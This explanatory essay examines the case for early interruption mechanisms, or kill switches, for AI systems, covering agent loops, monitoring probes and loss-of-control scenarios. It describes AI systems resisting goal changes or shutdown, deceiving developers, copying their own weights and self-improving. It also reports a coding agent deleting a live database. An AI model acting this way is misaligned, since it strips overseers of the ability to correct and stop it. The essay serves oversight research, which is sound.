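# Catastrophic and runaway AI behaviour as a reason for early interruption mechanisms

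## What the argument for early interruption claims

An interruption mechanism is any dedicated means of pausing or stopping an artificial intelligence (AI) system while it is running. Journalists and legislators usually call it a kill switch, though it need not be a single switch. The idea comes from heavy industry, where refineries and chemical plants have emergency systems that halt a process under hazardous conditions. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies the idea to AI, describing a mechanism that would quickly interrupt a system, or restrict what it can do, during a harmful incident. Hall reported in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that by September 2026 a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic had raised the idea of making such mechanisms mandatory, and that a bipartisan bill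 in the US Congress would require developers to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products.

Advocates of early interruption claim that some AI behaviour must be stopped before the damage shows, and sooner than a human supervisor would manage to stop it. This goes further than the view that people should eventually turn off a malfunctioning program, which hardly anyone disputes.

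### Four premises and a conclusion

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Some AI behaviour could cause severe and irreversible harm.
2. That behaviour could unfold faster than ordinary human oversight can respond.
3. There is an earlier point at which a person or an automatic system can recognise it.
4. Stopping the system at that point works, and costs less than the harm avoided.

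Therefore AI systems warrant dedicated interruption mechanisms, in place before anyone needs them.

The argument needs all four premises. Without premise 1, there is nothing worth preventing, and without premise 2, the people already supervising the system can handle the problem. If premise 3 fails, nobody knows when to use the mechanism. If premise 4 fails, interruption either does nothing or does more damage than the behaviour it was meant to stop.

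The claim that catastrophic behaviour is unlikely is an objection to premise 1. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed, reports that experts disagree deeply about this. Some find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. Others find them implausible, either because they think AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities or because they think monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour and prevent it. Only the doubt about capabilities counts against premise 1. Sceptics who rely on monitoring assume that someone will spot the behaviour and stop it in time, which is what premises 3 and 4 assert, so they have a reason to want good interruption mechanisms.

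The other main objection is that nobody can reliably predict such behaviour from signals inside the model. This challenges only part of premise 3, because the recognisable early point might lie in what the system does, such as asking to delete a database or reaching a spending total. The argument could therefore survive the complete failure of internal signals, but in a weaker form, with later triggers and less time to act on them. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND Corporation study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), raises a more general worry. It found no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response, which limits the usefulness of any alarm.

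Premises 2 and 3 are also in tension. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) thinks some incidents could happen too fast for human decision-making and be very hard to detect in time. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, expects control to be lost gradually, which leaves time for early detection. But a gradual loss also leaves time for ordinary oversight, which makes the special mechanism less necessary, whereas a very fast loss would require the mechanism but give little warning. The argument is strongest between these extremes, for behaviour that moves quickly once under way but is preceded by signs a machine could detect in time.

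The objections to premise 4 are more practical. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, told Hall that companies lack the incentive to use even a simple kill switch, because a shutdown would hurt their operations and competitive position. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) distinguishes four ways control can fail: the controller gives a bad order despite good information; the controller gives a bad order because of late or wrong information; nobody carries out a correct order properly; or the system receives the order but does not respond as expected. The second is a failure of premise 3. The other three, which include a company ignoring an alarm, are failures of premise 4.

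### Catastrophic, runaway and out of control

AI behaviour is catastrophic when it causes very large harm that is hard or impossible to reverse. It is runaway when it continues or grows past its intended limits because nothing in the process itself stops it. People often use the terms together, but "catastrophic" describes the outcome and "runaway" the process, so either can occur without the other.

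Runaway behaviour without catastrophe is fairly mundane. It typically involves an agent, a language model that takes a series of actions with tools to complete a task. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026), a guide to one popular agent, describes a simple query that should have taken a few hundred tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The model kept fetching the full contents of a file to compare them, used millions of tokens, and ran up a bill of several hundred dollars. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 63 confirmed overspending incidents from public bug reports filed between 2023 and 2026. The largest cost about $2,150. Khan searched projects where such complaints had already surfaced, so the count doesn't measure how common the problem is, and firms with bigger losses may prefer not to report them publicly.

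Hou, Wang and colleagues (*When Agents Do Not Stop*, 2026) looked for the underlying fault in program code. They call it an infinite agentic loop, a feedback path that keeps triggering model calls, tools or other agents with no effective condition for ending. Their scanner checked 6,549 agent projects and flagged 74 possible cases. The researchers confirmed 68 of these by hand, in 47 projects. Those 47 are under 1% of the projects scanned, though the count includes only loops that this scanner could find.

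An experiment in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) produced a borderline case. Agents kept up a conversation for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. It looked like a runaway loop until the researchers learned that a user had stepped in every few messages to make them write more. The conversation falls outside the definition because the user was keeping it going.

A failure can also be catastrophic without looping or growing as a runaway process does. An incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, shows how. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent working in the company's test environment ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting some stored data. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, that single call wiped the live database and its backups in nine seconds. The cloud host later restored the data, and losing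 car reservations would not be a catastrophe in any case, but the same kind of deletion would be catastrophic if it destroyed something large and irreplaceable. A cap on steps or spending would not have helped, because one step was enough. In Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, the founder complained that no confirmation was required before the deletion.

Loss of control is narrower than either term. Bengio and colleagues reserve it for cases in which general-purpose AI, whether a single system or several, comes to run beyond the control of any person, and people could win that control back only at extreme cost or not at all. PocketOS never came close to this, since the company could simply stop using the agent. Loss of control would require AI systems capable of undermining human control, a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, and a deployment that gives them the access and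 opportunity, all together. Interruption mostly reduces the opportunity, by shortening the time in which a system can act.

Other definitions of loss of control are looser. Somani and colleagues count cases in which human oversight "fails to adequately constrain" an autonomous AI, with potentially catastrophic consequences. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes people passively ceding control as well as AI systems actively undermining it. Bengio and colleagues leave the passive kind out of their discussion. That seems right for the purposes of interruption, because if a society drifts into depending on AI over many years, there is no obvious moment at which to stop anything. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) raises the more basic problem that much of this literature never defines the control people are supposed to lose.

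Gruetzemacher, who adopts the strict definition, observes that if control cannot be regained, people can only plan to prevent its loss, not to respond to it. An interruption mechanism therefore has to act while recovery is still possible. Although how a system might get past that point depends on the scenario, the places where someone could step in follow from the way agents are built.

### How an agent works and where to stop it

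*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps followed by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When a user asks Codex to add a diagram to a project's README file, for example, the program around the model, called the harness, combines the request with its standing instructions and a list of available tools. The software then converts this combined text, the prompt, into tokens, each represented by a whole number.

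The model then does arithmetic on those numbers in many successive layers, and the intermediate values are called its activations. The calculation produces one new token, which is added to the text, and then repeats to produce the next. The early tokens are often a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that the model writes before it answers or acts. The model then writes either a reply to the user or a tool call, which is a written request for the harness to do something, such as run a command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and sends everything back to the model. This can happen hundreds of times before the model writes a final message instead of another tool call.

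The model produces only text, so its actions pass through the harness before they reach the world. The loop normally ends when the model's output contains no more tool requests, so the usual stopping condition depends on the same model one might want to stop. Hou and colleagues do not count this kind of exit as an effective bound.

The earliest point to intervene is during generation. A system that monitors the activations or the chain of thought as they appear can stop the model before it finishes writing a tool call. The agent has not acted yet, so a mistaken stop may waste only a little computing time, but there is also the least evidence to justify stopping it.

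The next opportunity to interrupt is just before an action, when the harness holds a finished tool call and checks it against a rule, or asks another model or a person to approve it. PocketOS lacked this check. It suits irreversible actions particularly well, because they are few and worth a delay. Asking a person to approve all of several hundred calls would make an agent much less useful.

A stop at the end of a session is cruder. The harness can close the session when it reaches a limit on turns, time or spending, and a reviewer can then read the full record before releasing the work or allowing another session. Popular agent-building toolkits already include such limits, but Hou and colleagues note that developers leave them out, set them badly or place them where they do not cover the loop. Even a well-placed limit does not prevent the agent from doing something irreversible before the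 session ends.

Operators can also act on a fleet of agents at once by suspending every copy of a model or cutting the channel the copies use to coordinate. When the problem is many systems interacting too fast, rather than one system working against its operators, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which interrupt activity automatically when a measured quantity crosses a limit. Stock exchanges halt trading and nuclear reactors shut down this way. He adds that if the breaker fails, the system should end up disconnected.

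The last points of control are the network, the chips and the power supply. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that each allows narrow and broad stops, such as blocking one internet address or many, or disconnecting one chip or a whole data centre. Whoever holds the control may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI system, so somebody has to find and reach them. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that chips could stop working unless they receive a regular keep-alive message, perhaps every minute. In the same article, Vermeer calls a local cut-off technically trivial ("You literally unplug a cable") and a global one almost impossible.

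Gruetzemacher expects that an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure would affect billions of people through its effects on medicine, food and water. He thinks automatic breakers are generally unsuitable for such infrastructure because of the harm a false alarm would do. The standard of proof for stopping an AI therefore has to depend on how much harm the interruption itself could cause. A weak suspicion may justify holding one tool call for review, but it could not justify turning off a power grid.

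### Signals, alarms and their errors

A monitor is any system that observes another model and scores or flags its behaviour. Some monitors read only outputs and actions, while others use internal signals, which are evidence from the model's activations or chain of thought. The most common tool for reading activations is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a property such as deception. Researchers train it on activations from honest and deceptive examples. The simplest probe computes a weighted sum of the activations that is high for one group and low for the other.

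A probe of this kind gives a score, and somebody must choose the threshold at which the score raises an alarm. The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that raise the alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that do. Changing the threshold to catch more harmful cases also flags more harmless ones.

Suppose a probe scores fifteen sessions from 0 to 100. The five harmful sessions score 95, 80, 75, 70 and 40, and the ten harmless ones score 85, 50, 35, 30, 25, 20, 15, 10, 5 and 2. With an alarm threshold of 60, the probe catches four of the five harmful sessions, a detection rate of 80%, and wrongly flags one of the ten harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 10%. Raising the threshold to 90 eliminates the false positive but reduces the detection rate to 20%.

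Researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The five harmful and ten harmless sessions here form 50 pairs. The harmful session with a score of 95 ranks above all ten harmless ones, those with 80, 75 and 70 each rank above nine, and the one with 40 ranks above eight. The harmful session therefore ranks higher in 45 of the 50 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.90 whether the threshold is set to catch 80% of the harmful sessions or 20%.

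Real detectors show the same gap. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by agents reached an AUROC of 0.979, but it detected 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a false-positive rate of 2% and only 18.9% at 1%. The paper counts detections per run but false positives per turn, so a long harmless run is more likely to set off the alarm than these rates suggest.

Whether that defeats premise 3 depends partly on the alternatives, since a probe that misses a lot can still be better than other monitors. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that deception probes can respond to irrelevant patterns and flag honest answers. A single general-purpose probe raised AUROC by only 0.032, whereas choosing the best probe for each type of deception in hindsight raised it by 0.108. *Telling FIBS* (2026) compared probes with monitors that read an agent's text.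 At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps after sabotage began than the text monitors did, and on one large model it led a separate monitoring model by 25 to 28 percentage points.

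## The scenarios in which AI behaviour runs out of control

### Turing, Wiener and Good

The fear that machines might take over from people is older than the computer. Samuel Butler wrote about it in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, which Alan Turing cited in a talk of about 1951, *Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory*. Turing argued that thinking machines would soon surpass human abilities because they would not die and could improve each other's thinking. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," he concluded. In a BBC broadcast of the same period, he briefly mentioned an interruption mechanism, "turning off the power at strategic moments", but he thought people would feel humbled even if it worked.

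The mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people might fail to stop a machine in time even with a working switch. If the machine handles its data faster than people can follow, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He compared the operator, who can act but lacks the necessary information, to a patient with ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand because he cannot feel where his limbs are.

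The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, was more hopeful, and thought human survival depended on the early construction of a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. It would be the last invention people ever needed to make. Quotations of Good sometimes end there, but *The Coming Technological Singularity* also quotes his condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good's account of the mechanism has held up better than his prediction that the machine would more probably than not be built in the twentieth century.

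Later writers developed these remarks into separate scenarios. The six below differ widely in how fast they would unfold and how much an early stop would help.

### An optimiser that overshoots its purpose

Wiener gives the example of a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity. A mountain of unsaleable bottles may bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The trouble starts when people give a system a measure that stands in for what they want. Raising the measure serves their purpose at first, but past some point it no longer does. The system does not detect the change, so it continues.

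Suppose each bottle costs 20 cents to make and sells for 30, and customers want only 10,000 a day. A factory that makes 10,000 bottles a day earns $1,000. If it makes 20,000, it spends $4,000 but still takes in $3,000, so it loses $1,000 a day. Its productivity score doubles, however, so anyone watching only the score would think the factory was doing better.

Learning systems can acquire the wrong measure of success on their own. The Institute for Security and Technology lists this fault, called goal misgeneralisation, among its seven indicators of loss of control. The system competently pursues an unintended objective that worked in training but causes harm in new situations. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) described another variant, in which the measure is stored inside the machine. A chess robot whose goal is to maximise its internal count of wins can increase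 the count without playing chess.

How fast the harm grows depends on what the system controls. Unsold bottles pile up over months, and the owner can stop production on any day and lose only the stock made so far. Wiener's more serious case is a machine that learns from war games when to launch weapons. If the game's scoring rules differ from what the country wants, the machine could win on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart", including national survival. To prevent that, its operators would have to stop the machine before the first launch.

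In the factory, a stop only has to halt the production line and cancel any orders the system has placed. The owner still holds the controls, and the system does nothing to keep him from using them. A simple alarm would also work if it tracked a quantity the system is not trying to raise, such as sales, but someone has to think of that quantity beforehand.

### An agent that protects its goal

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the example of an AI that takes whatever action it predicts will lead to the most paperclips. If it can predict the effects of its own destruction, it will predict that being destroyed would lead to fewer paperclips. Staying in operation therefore becomes useful for making paperclips, although nobody asked for it. Bostrom used the term instrumental convergence for the general pattern, in which very different final goals make the same intermediate steps useful.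 These steps include survival, keeping the goal unchanged and acquiring resources.

Omohundro used economics to reach much the same conclusion in his 2008 talk. He relied on the expected utility theorem, which holds that an agent with consistent preferences behaves as if it gave every outcome a number, called its utility, and chose the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. An agent with inconsistent preferences can waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever without ending up better off. Omohundro reasoned that a system able to rewrite itself would remove such inconsistencies and come to resemble the ideal agent of economics.

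Suppose a chess robot predicts that it will win 1,000 more games if it keeps its present goal, but only 10 if someone changes the goal to playing checkers. Judged by its present goal, preventing the change is better. Similar reasoning favours avoiding shutdown and acquiring computers and money. It also favours deceiving developers about the goal if they would correct it once they saw it. Such a system would behave well as long as people could stop it and change its conduct only when they no longer could, a possibility that Bostrom later named the treacherous turn.

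The argument for instrumental convergence is limited to capable planners with open-ended goals. Omohundro observed that economic competition and evolution remove only the irrationalities that rivals are currently exploiting. He expected self-modification to push systems towards ideal agency, but a language model that people train and then release may never have modified itself. Power is also of little use to an agent whose goal is short-term. An agent that has to book a flight by noon gains nothing from owning a data centre. Whether current models behave like capable planners with open-ended goals has to be tested by experiment.

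If AI behaviour did run out of control, it could do so slowly at first and then quickly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) quotes Hemingway's phrase "Gradually, and then suddenly." The institute's warning scale runs from 0 to 5. At level 3, deployed systems show the same worrying pattern in several places, but people can still intervene and correct it. At level 4, that ability may start to break down, and the signs include strategic concealment and measurable harm. Stopping a system is more useful at level 3 than at level 4, but a system that concealed its aims well might show no signs at level 3.

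The time to stop a runaway AI system is while it runs on hardware its operators control and has no money, accounts or helpers elsewhere. After that, operators would have to stop every copy of the system and every program it had started. The case for early interruption relies most on signals from inside the model in this scenario, because the system's outward behaviour might look normal until very late.

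### A model that copies itself

A trained model is stored in files of numbers called weights. If a person or the model itself moves these files to another computer with enough suitable chips, the model can run there, and the developer's off switch does not work on that computer.

*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives two reasons why a goal-directed system might copy itself. Losing one copy is less serious when others exist, especially if they are far apart, and several copies may achieve more than one could. The scenario does not depend on these motives, though. An agent might copy its weights because a user told it to, or because a second copy looked like a sensible way to finish a job on time.

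Copying a model's weights out over a network takes time, and the developer can partly control how long. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and the outgoing connection carries a billion bits a second. The copy takes 8,000 seconds, a little over two hours. On a connection a hundred times slower, it takes more than nine days. An ordinary network monitor can also measure a large unexplained transfer without anyone knowing what the model is trying to do.

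Once a copy is running elsewhere, the opportunity to interrupt it passes quickly. If every copy set up one more each day, a single copy would become 8 after three days and 1,024 after ten. Gruetzemacher uses the term "self-exfiltration window" for the short period in which a highly capable system has become independent but still relies on computers and network links that people can identify. He contrasts such a system with a swarm of much less capable agents that replicate across cloud services and consumer devices. The swarm is very hard to eradicate because it has so many members in so many places.

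So stopping the AI requires more parties to act as it spreads. Before the transfer ends, cutting one company's outgoing connection is enough. During the window, a few hosting companies have to act. To stop a swarm, the owners of a great many machines in many countries would all have to act, and Gruetzemacher warns that dormant copies could start up again when the restrictions are lifted.

### AI that designs its successors

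Good's intelligence explosion is a process of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better one and the better one does the same. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky analyses it as "cognitive reinvestment" and notes that many people have since questioned Good's certainty. Whether an explosion would happen depends largely on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder.

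If the first generation takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the generations take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and so on. However many there are, they all fit within 24 months, because 12 ÷ (1 − ½) = 24, so this self-improvement is an explosion. If the easy gains run out instead and each generation takes 50% longer than the last, the fifth alone takes about five years, so self-improvement continues without an explosion.

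If each generation gets a month-long safety review, the reviewers fall behind in the fast case. The fourth generation arrives after 22.5 months and the fifth about three weeks later, before the review of the fourth is finished, and the backlog grows with each generation after that. A rule for pausing would have to be in force by the fourth generation at the latest, when the systems might look impressive but still manageable. The review would need to examine goals as well as abilities because, as Omohundro points out, a system that improves itself carelessly may alter its goal slightly, and the altered goal then governs everything it does afterwards.

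A developer can interrupt AI self-improvement between models, since a new model normally requires a training run on a large number of chips, and the developer can refuse to start the next run until reviewers have approved the last model. Omohundro considers it hopeless to keep capable systems from improving themselves, because a system that would benefit from an improvement will treat any barrier as another problem to solve. That may be right for a system already acting independently, but a company that uses AI to design its next model still schedules the training and pays for the electricity.

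The harder problem is stopping everyone who could continue the chain. If one developer pauses and a rival does not, the explosion happens at the rival. An automatic mechanism inside one company cannot prevent that, so this scenario calls for agreements between companies or governments as much as for off switches.

### Agents that set each other off

Gruetzemacher describes a "cascade event" as a rapid feedback loop or spreading failure among loosely connected AI systems that outpaces human oversight without any of the systems planning it. He compares it to a flash crash, a sudden collapse in market prices. His examples include automated competition for resources that drains energy supplies or financial liquidity before people can intervene.

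Two purchasing agents bidding for the same computing capacity might each have the sensible instruction to offer 5% more than the other. If they take turns and a new bid arrives every second, the price doubles in 15 seconds and is almost 19 times as high after a minute. An automatic breaker that halts trading when the price doubles would stop the escalation before a manager had time to read an email about it.

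Inspecting the internals of either agent would not help, because neither is doing anything wrong. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that groups of agents may behave in harmful ways that nobody could necessarily have predicted from the agents' individual properties. The stop therefore has to interrupt the connection between the two agents. That is easy if all the bids pass through one marketplace and difficult if the agents deal with each other directly. This is one reason to favour the controlled markets that the paper proposes, which are separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure.

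They are mainly concerned with a slower possibility, which they call patchwork AGI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do any task people routinely do. In the patchwork version, a network of agents has that ability, though no single agent does. To produce a financial analysis, one agent might ask a second to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to calculate trends. If agents divide up enough kinds of tasks this way, the network as a whole becomes generally capable.

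This could happen gradually as skills accumulate, or suddenly when someone introduces better software for assigning the work, and people might not notice at first. Tomašev and colleagues would look for networks that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. They accept that there may be no clear moment when this happens, in which case monitoring would have to use long-term trends as well as a threshold. A circuit breaker is much better suited to the bidding war than to the patchwork.

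### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes the last scenario, in which people lose control gradually and without a dramatic event. Companies and governments hand more and more work to AI because it does it better or more cheaply, and each decision is reasonable when they make it. Economies and states have served people partly because they depended on people to work, pay taxes and cooperate. As that dependence shrinks, institutions come under less pressure to respond to what people want.

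Gruetzemacher calls a similar process "slow capture". Over several years, people lose the skills to do what the AI systems do, and the bodies that supervise those systems lose control of them. Society may become unable to agree to shut the systems off, even if every system would obey a shutdown command.

When people depend on AI systems that do gradual harm, an early stop fails because it never looks worthwhile at the time. Suppose that giving up the systems in the first year would do 100 units of harm, and that this figure rises by 10 with each year of delay, while each year of dependence does 5. In any given year, waiting does 5 units of harm and stopping does at least 100, so people wait. After 30 years, the harm from waiting adds up to 150, which is more than stopping at the beginning would have done, and stopping would by then do 400. A person who compared the whole 30 years in advance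 would choose to stop at the beginning, but an alarm that responds only to the present danger would never go off.

The institute's *Q&A* describes the most dangerous case as one in which people lose control so gradually that they do not notice until it is too late. The remedies are also slow. For instance, hospitals and power companies could keep staff who can work without AI, and governments could set dates for reviewing what they have handed over to it. A stop would have to address society's dependence on the systems, and turning them off only exposes that dependence.

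### Accidental and adversarial loss of control

Gruetzemacher's taxonomy sorts scenarios like these by how people should respond. He first separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the second group, he proposes preparations that would make regaining control possible, though still costly. For example, robots could require regular cryptographic authorisation from equipment under human control, and power stations could keep a physical shutdown that no cyberattack can bypass.

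He then divides the costly incidents by cause. Loss of control is adversarial when an AI system intentionally undermines human control, as a power-seeking agent would. It is accidental when it results from the way systems and institutions fit together, and he counts cascades and gradual disempowerment as accidental. Wiener's bottle factory would also be accidental if it became serious enough to count.

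He assigns circuit breakers to accidental incidents because cutting the connection between the systems ends the incident, and no adversary adapts to the response. Operators can therefore let a breaker trip, find out what happened and reset it quickly. Breakers also face little political resistance because other industries already rely on them.

An adversary may adapt, or wait for the reset and resume. For adversarial incidents, Gruetzemacher wants a planned escalation from isolating particular systems, to disrupting networks, to shutting down infrastructure. Each step needs approval from a higher authority than the last and remains in force until people have verified that the threat is contained. The damage that justifies a step should be roughly as large as the damage the step would do. He took the idea of an escalation ladder from nuclear strategy, but his version is meant more to keep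 the response proportionate than to signal resolve.

The bidding war could involve both causes. Suppose one of the purchasing agents has copied itself to a second computing provider because that improved its chances of completing its task. When the price doubles, the breaker trips and stops the bidding, but the copy keeps running. If the operators treat the incident as accidental, they reset the market within minutes and leave the copy running. If they treat it as adversarial and seek authorisation before acting, the price is 19 times higher after the first minute of discussion.

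The sensible course is to let the breaker trip automatically and then apply the adversarial standard to the reset, so that trading resumes only when someone has accounted for every copy. Gruetzemacher's framework allows this, since he admits that the categories overlap and recommends that systems restart in a diagnostic safe mode after a breaker trips. But the case suggests that his division between accidental and adversarial incidents is a better guide to restoring a system than to stopping it, because nobody may know which kind of incident it is when the alarm sounds. He acknowledges that he has not worked out how to tell. In one of his accidental scenarios, AI systems embedded in several kinds of infrastructure reinforce each other's behaviour, which would look like hostile action from outside.

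Gradual disempowerment fits the scheme worst. The scheme classifies it as an accidental incident and therefore prescribes a circuit breaker, but circuit breakers suit processes that move too fast, and gradual disempowerment takes years.

### Where an early stop would help most

The argument for early interruption is strongest for cascades, optimisers that overshoot, and model weights that are being moved out of a developer's network, because the operator still holds the controls and can detect the problem in time with ordinary measurements from outside the model. For AI that designs its successors, the argument is good as long as review keeps pace and rivals accept the same rule. An agent that hides its aims is the hardest case to judge, because it most needs to be stopped early but shows the fewest outward signs of a problem. Gradual disempowerment is a serious worry, but it gives little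 support to the argument for kill switches.

| Scenario | Speed | Warning | Last useful stopping point | What a stop must reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser that overshoots | Seconds to months, depending on what it controls | The measure rises while a related quantity, such as sales, does not | Before the first irreversible result | The process and any orders it has placed |
| Agent that protects its goal | Slow preparation, possibly a quick finish | Little outward sign; perhaps internal signals | While it depends on hardware its operators control | Every copy, account and helper program |
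| Model that copies itself | Hours or days to leave, then rapid spread | A large unexplained outgoing transfer | Before the transfer ends, or soon after, while the hosts are few | The outgoing connection, then every host |
| AI that designs its successors | Months or years, possibly accelerating | Shorter gaps between generations | Before a new generation arrives faster than people can review the last | Training runs at every capable developer |
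| Agents that set each other off | Seconds or minutes; years for patchwork AGI | Sudden jumps in prices or activity | Before losses spread beyond the market or network | The connections between the agents |
| Gradual disempowerment | Years or decades | Loss of skills and weaker oversight | No clear point | Society's dependence on the systems |

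## When stopping early is worth the cost: the decision argument and its precedents

How much harm an early stop prevents depends on how the harm grows. Suppose a faulty AI agent starts doing damage, and its operators stop it either after 2 hours or after 26 hours because nobody noticed on the first day.

### What a day's delay costs

If the harm doubles every 6 hours, the extra 24 hours contain four doublings, so the later stop allows 16 times the harm. A delay of w hours multiplies harm that doubles every d hours by 2^(w/d). This factor is the same whenever the delay begins, so a second day multiplies the harm by 16 again. A day's delay would multiply the harm by only 4 if it doubled every 12 hours, but by 256 if it doubled every 3 hours.

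An agent that wastes a steady $1,000 an hour has wasted $2,000 after 2 hours and $26,000 after 26, but another day would not quite double the total. Harm can also level off. An agent that overwrites a company's records at random will increasingly hit records it has already ruined. If it ruins half of the intact records every hour, three-quarters are ruined after 2 hours and nearly all after 26, so stopping it at 26 hours instead of 2 allows only about a third more harm. Someone would have to stop the agent within the first hour to save most of the records.

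When the harm comes in a single irreversible step, like the deletion at PocketOS, the value of stopping early depends only on when that step happens. If the step happens in the tenth hour, the early stop prevents all the harm and the late stop prevents none. If it happens in the first minute, both stops are too late.

| How the harm grows | After 2 hours | After 26 hours | After 50 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
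| Starts at $1,000 and doubles every 6 hours | $1,260 | $20,200 | $322,500 |
| Adds $1,000 every hour | $2,000 | $26,000 | $50,000 |
| Ruins half of what is left every hour, out of $100,000 | $75,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Destroys $100,000 in one step in the tenth hour | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

After 2 hours, the doubling harm is the smallest of the three that have begun. Operators who ranked problems by the damage so far would deal with it last, although it ends up the largest by far. An alarm should therefore track how fast a quantity is growing as well as its size. The factor of 16 applies only while there is room to grow, because any real process eventually runs out of money, machines or victims.

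### A rule for stopping on weak evidence

Operators usually have to decide before they know whether an alarm is true. Let p be the probability that it is true, C the cost of a needless stop, and B the harm that a justified stop averts, net of what the stop itself costs. If the operators stop the agent, there is a probability of 1 − p that they waste C. If they let it run, there is a probability of p that they lose B. On average, stopping is better when

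pB > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > C/(B + C).

Suppose a needless stop wastes $10,000 of work and a justified one averts $100 million of harm. The operators should then stop the agent if the probability that the alarm is true exceeds 10,000/100,010,000, or about 0.01%. If a justified stop averts only $1 million, the threshold rises to 10,000/1,010,000, or about 1%, so they should still stop the agent even if they are 99% sure the alarm is false.

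Doctors have reasoned this way for decades. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces the idea to a 1975 article by Pauker and Kassirer in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and describes the threshold as a trade-off between failing to treat a sick patient and treating a healthy one. *The threshold model revisited* gives the expected value of each choice. If p is the probability that the patient is sick, treatment is worth p·U₁ + (1 − p)·U₂ and no treatment is worth p·U₃ + (1 − p)·U₄, where U₁ and U₃ are the outcomes for a sick patient and U₂ and U₄ are the outcomes for a healthy one. Treatment is better when p(U₁ − U₃) > (1 − p)(U₄ − U₂), which is the stopping rule with B = U₁ − U₃ and C = U₄ − U₂.

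A doctor can often estimate these quantities from thousands of earlier patients. No comparable record of AI catastrophes exists, which is a good reason to be careful with the very small thresholds the formula produces.

### What the rule leaves out

The low thresholds apply only when stopping does little harm, and some stops endanger people. If an AI system dispatches ambulances, a needless shutdown could kill patients. If that harm were as large as the harm a justified stop would prevent, the threshold would be 50%. For shutdowns of critical infrastructure, Gruetzemacher wants very high confidence that the threat is real. He also suggests stockpiling food and medicine and building spare power capacity, partly so that officials would be more willing to order a shutdown. These preparations reduce C, which lowers the threshold even if the alarm is no better.

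The rule also treats each alarm separately, but people remember earlier ones. At a threshold of 0.01%, operators may have to make 10,000 needless stops for each justified one. At $10,000 each, those stops cost $100 million, the same as the harm averted, but after the first few hundred the operators may no longer think stopping is worthwhile. If they come to ignore four alarms in five, the mechanism averts only a fifth of the harm it could have. This is a serious problem for rare behaviour, where false alarms can greatly outnumber true ones even with an accurate detector. An automatic stop keeps responding after many false alarms, but its owner can turn it off.

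B is often a guess, which makes the threshold a guess too. If the harm could equally well be $1 million or $100 million, the average is $50.5 million and the threshold is about 0.02%, so the larger guess almost entirely determines the answer. Someone who puts B at $10 trillion gets a threshold of one in a billion. That would justify stopping practically any AI system on any pretext, since nobody can show that a probability is lower than that. The rule is useful when both numbers come from experience.

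Harm already done should not count towards B, because stopping the agent does not undo it. When an agent has already ruined nearly all the records it can reach, an emergency stop would save almost nothing, even though operators may feel they must act at once.

Finally, operators can often investigate before they decide. Suppose p is 10%, B is $1 million and C is $50,000. The threshold is about 5%, so under the rule the operator should stop. But if an hour's investigation would settle the question, and a true alarm would mean $100,000 of extra harm in that hour, then waiting costs $10,000 on average, while stopping immediately wastes $45,000 on average. Waiting is better here, but stopping immediately would be better if the harm grew ten times as fast or if the next step were irreversible.

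### The flash crash of May 2010

Of the automatic stops in other industries that advocates cite as precedents, stock market halts have the longest public record of successes and failures.

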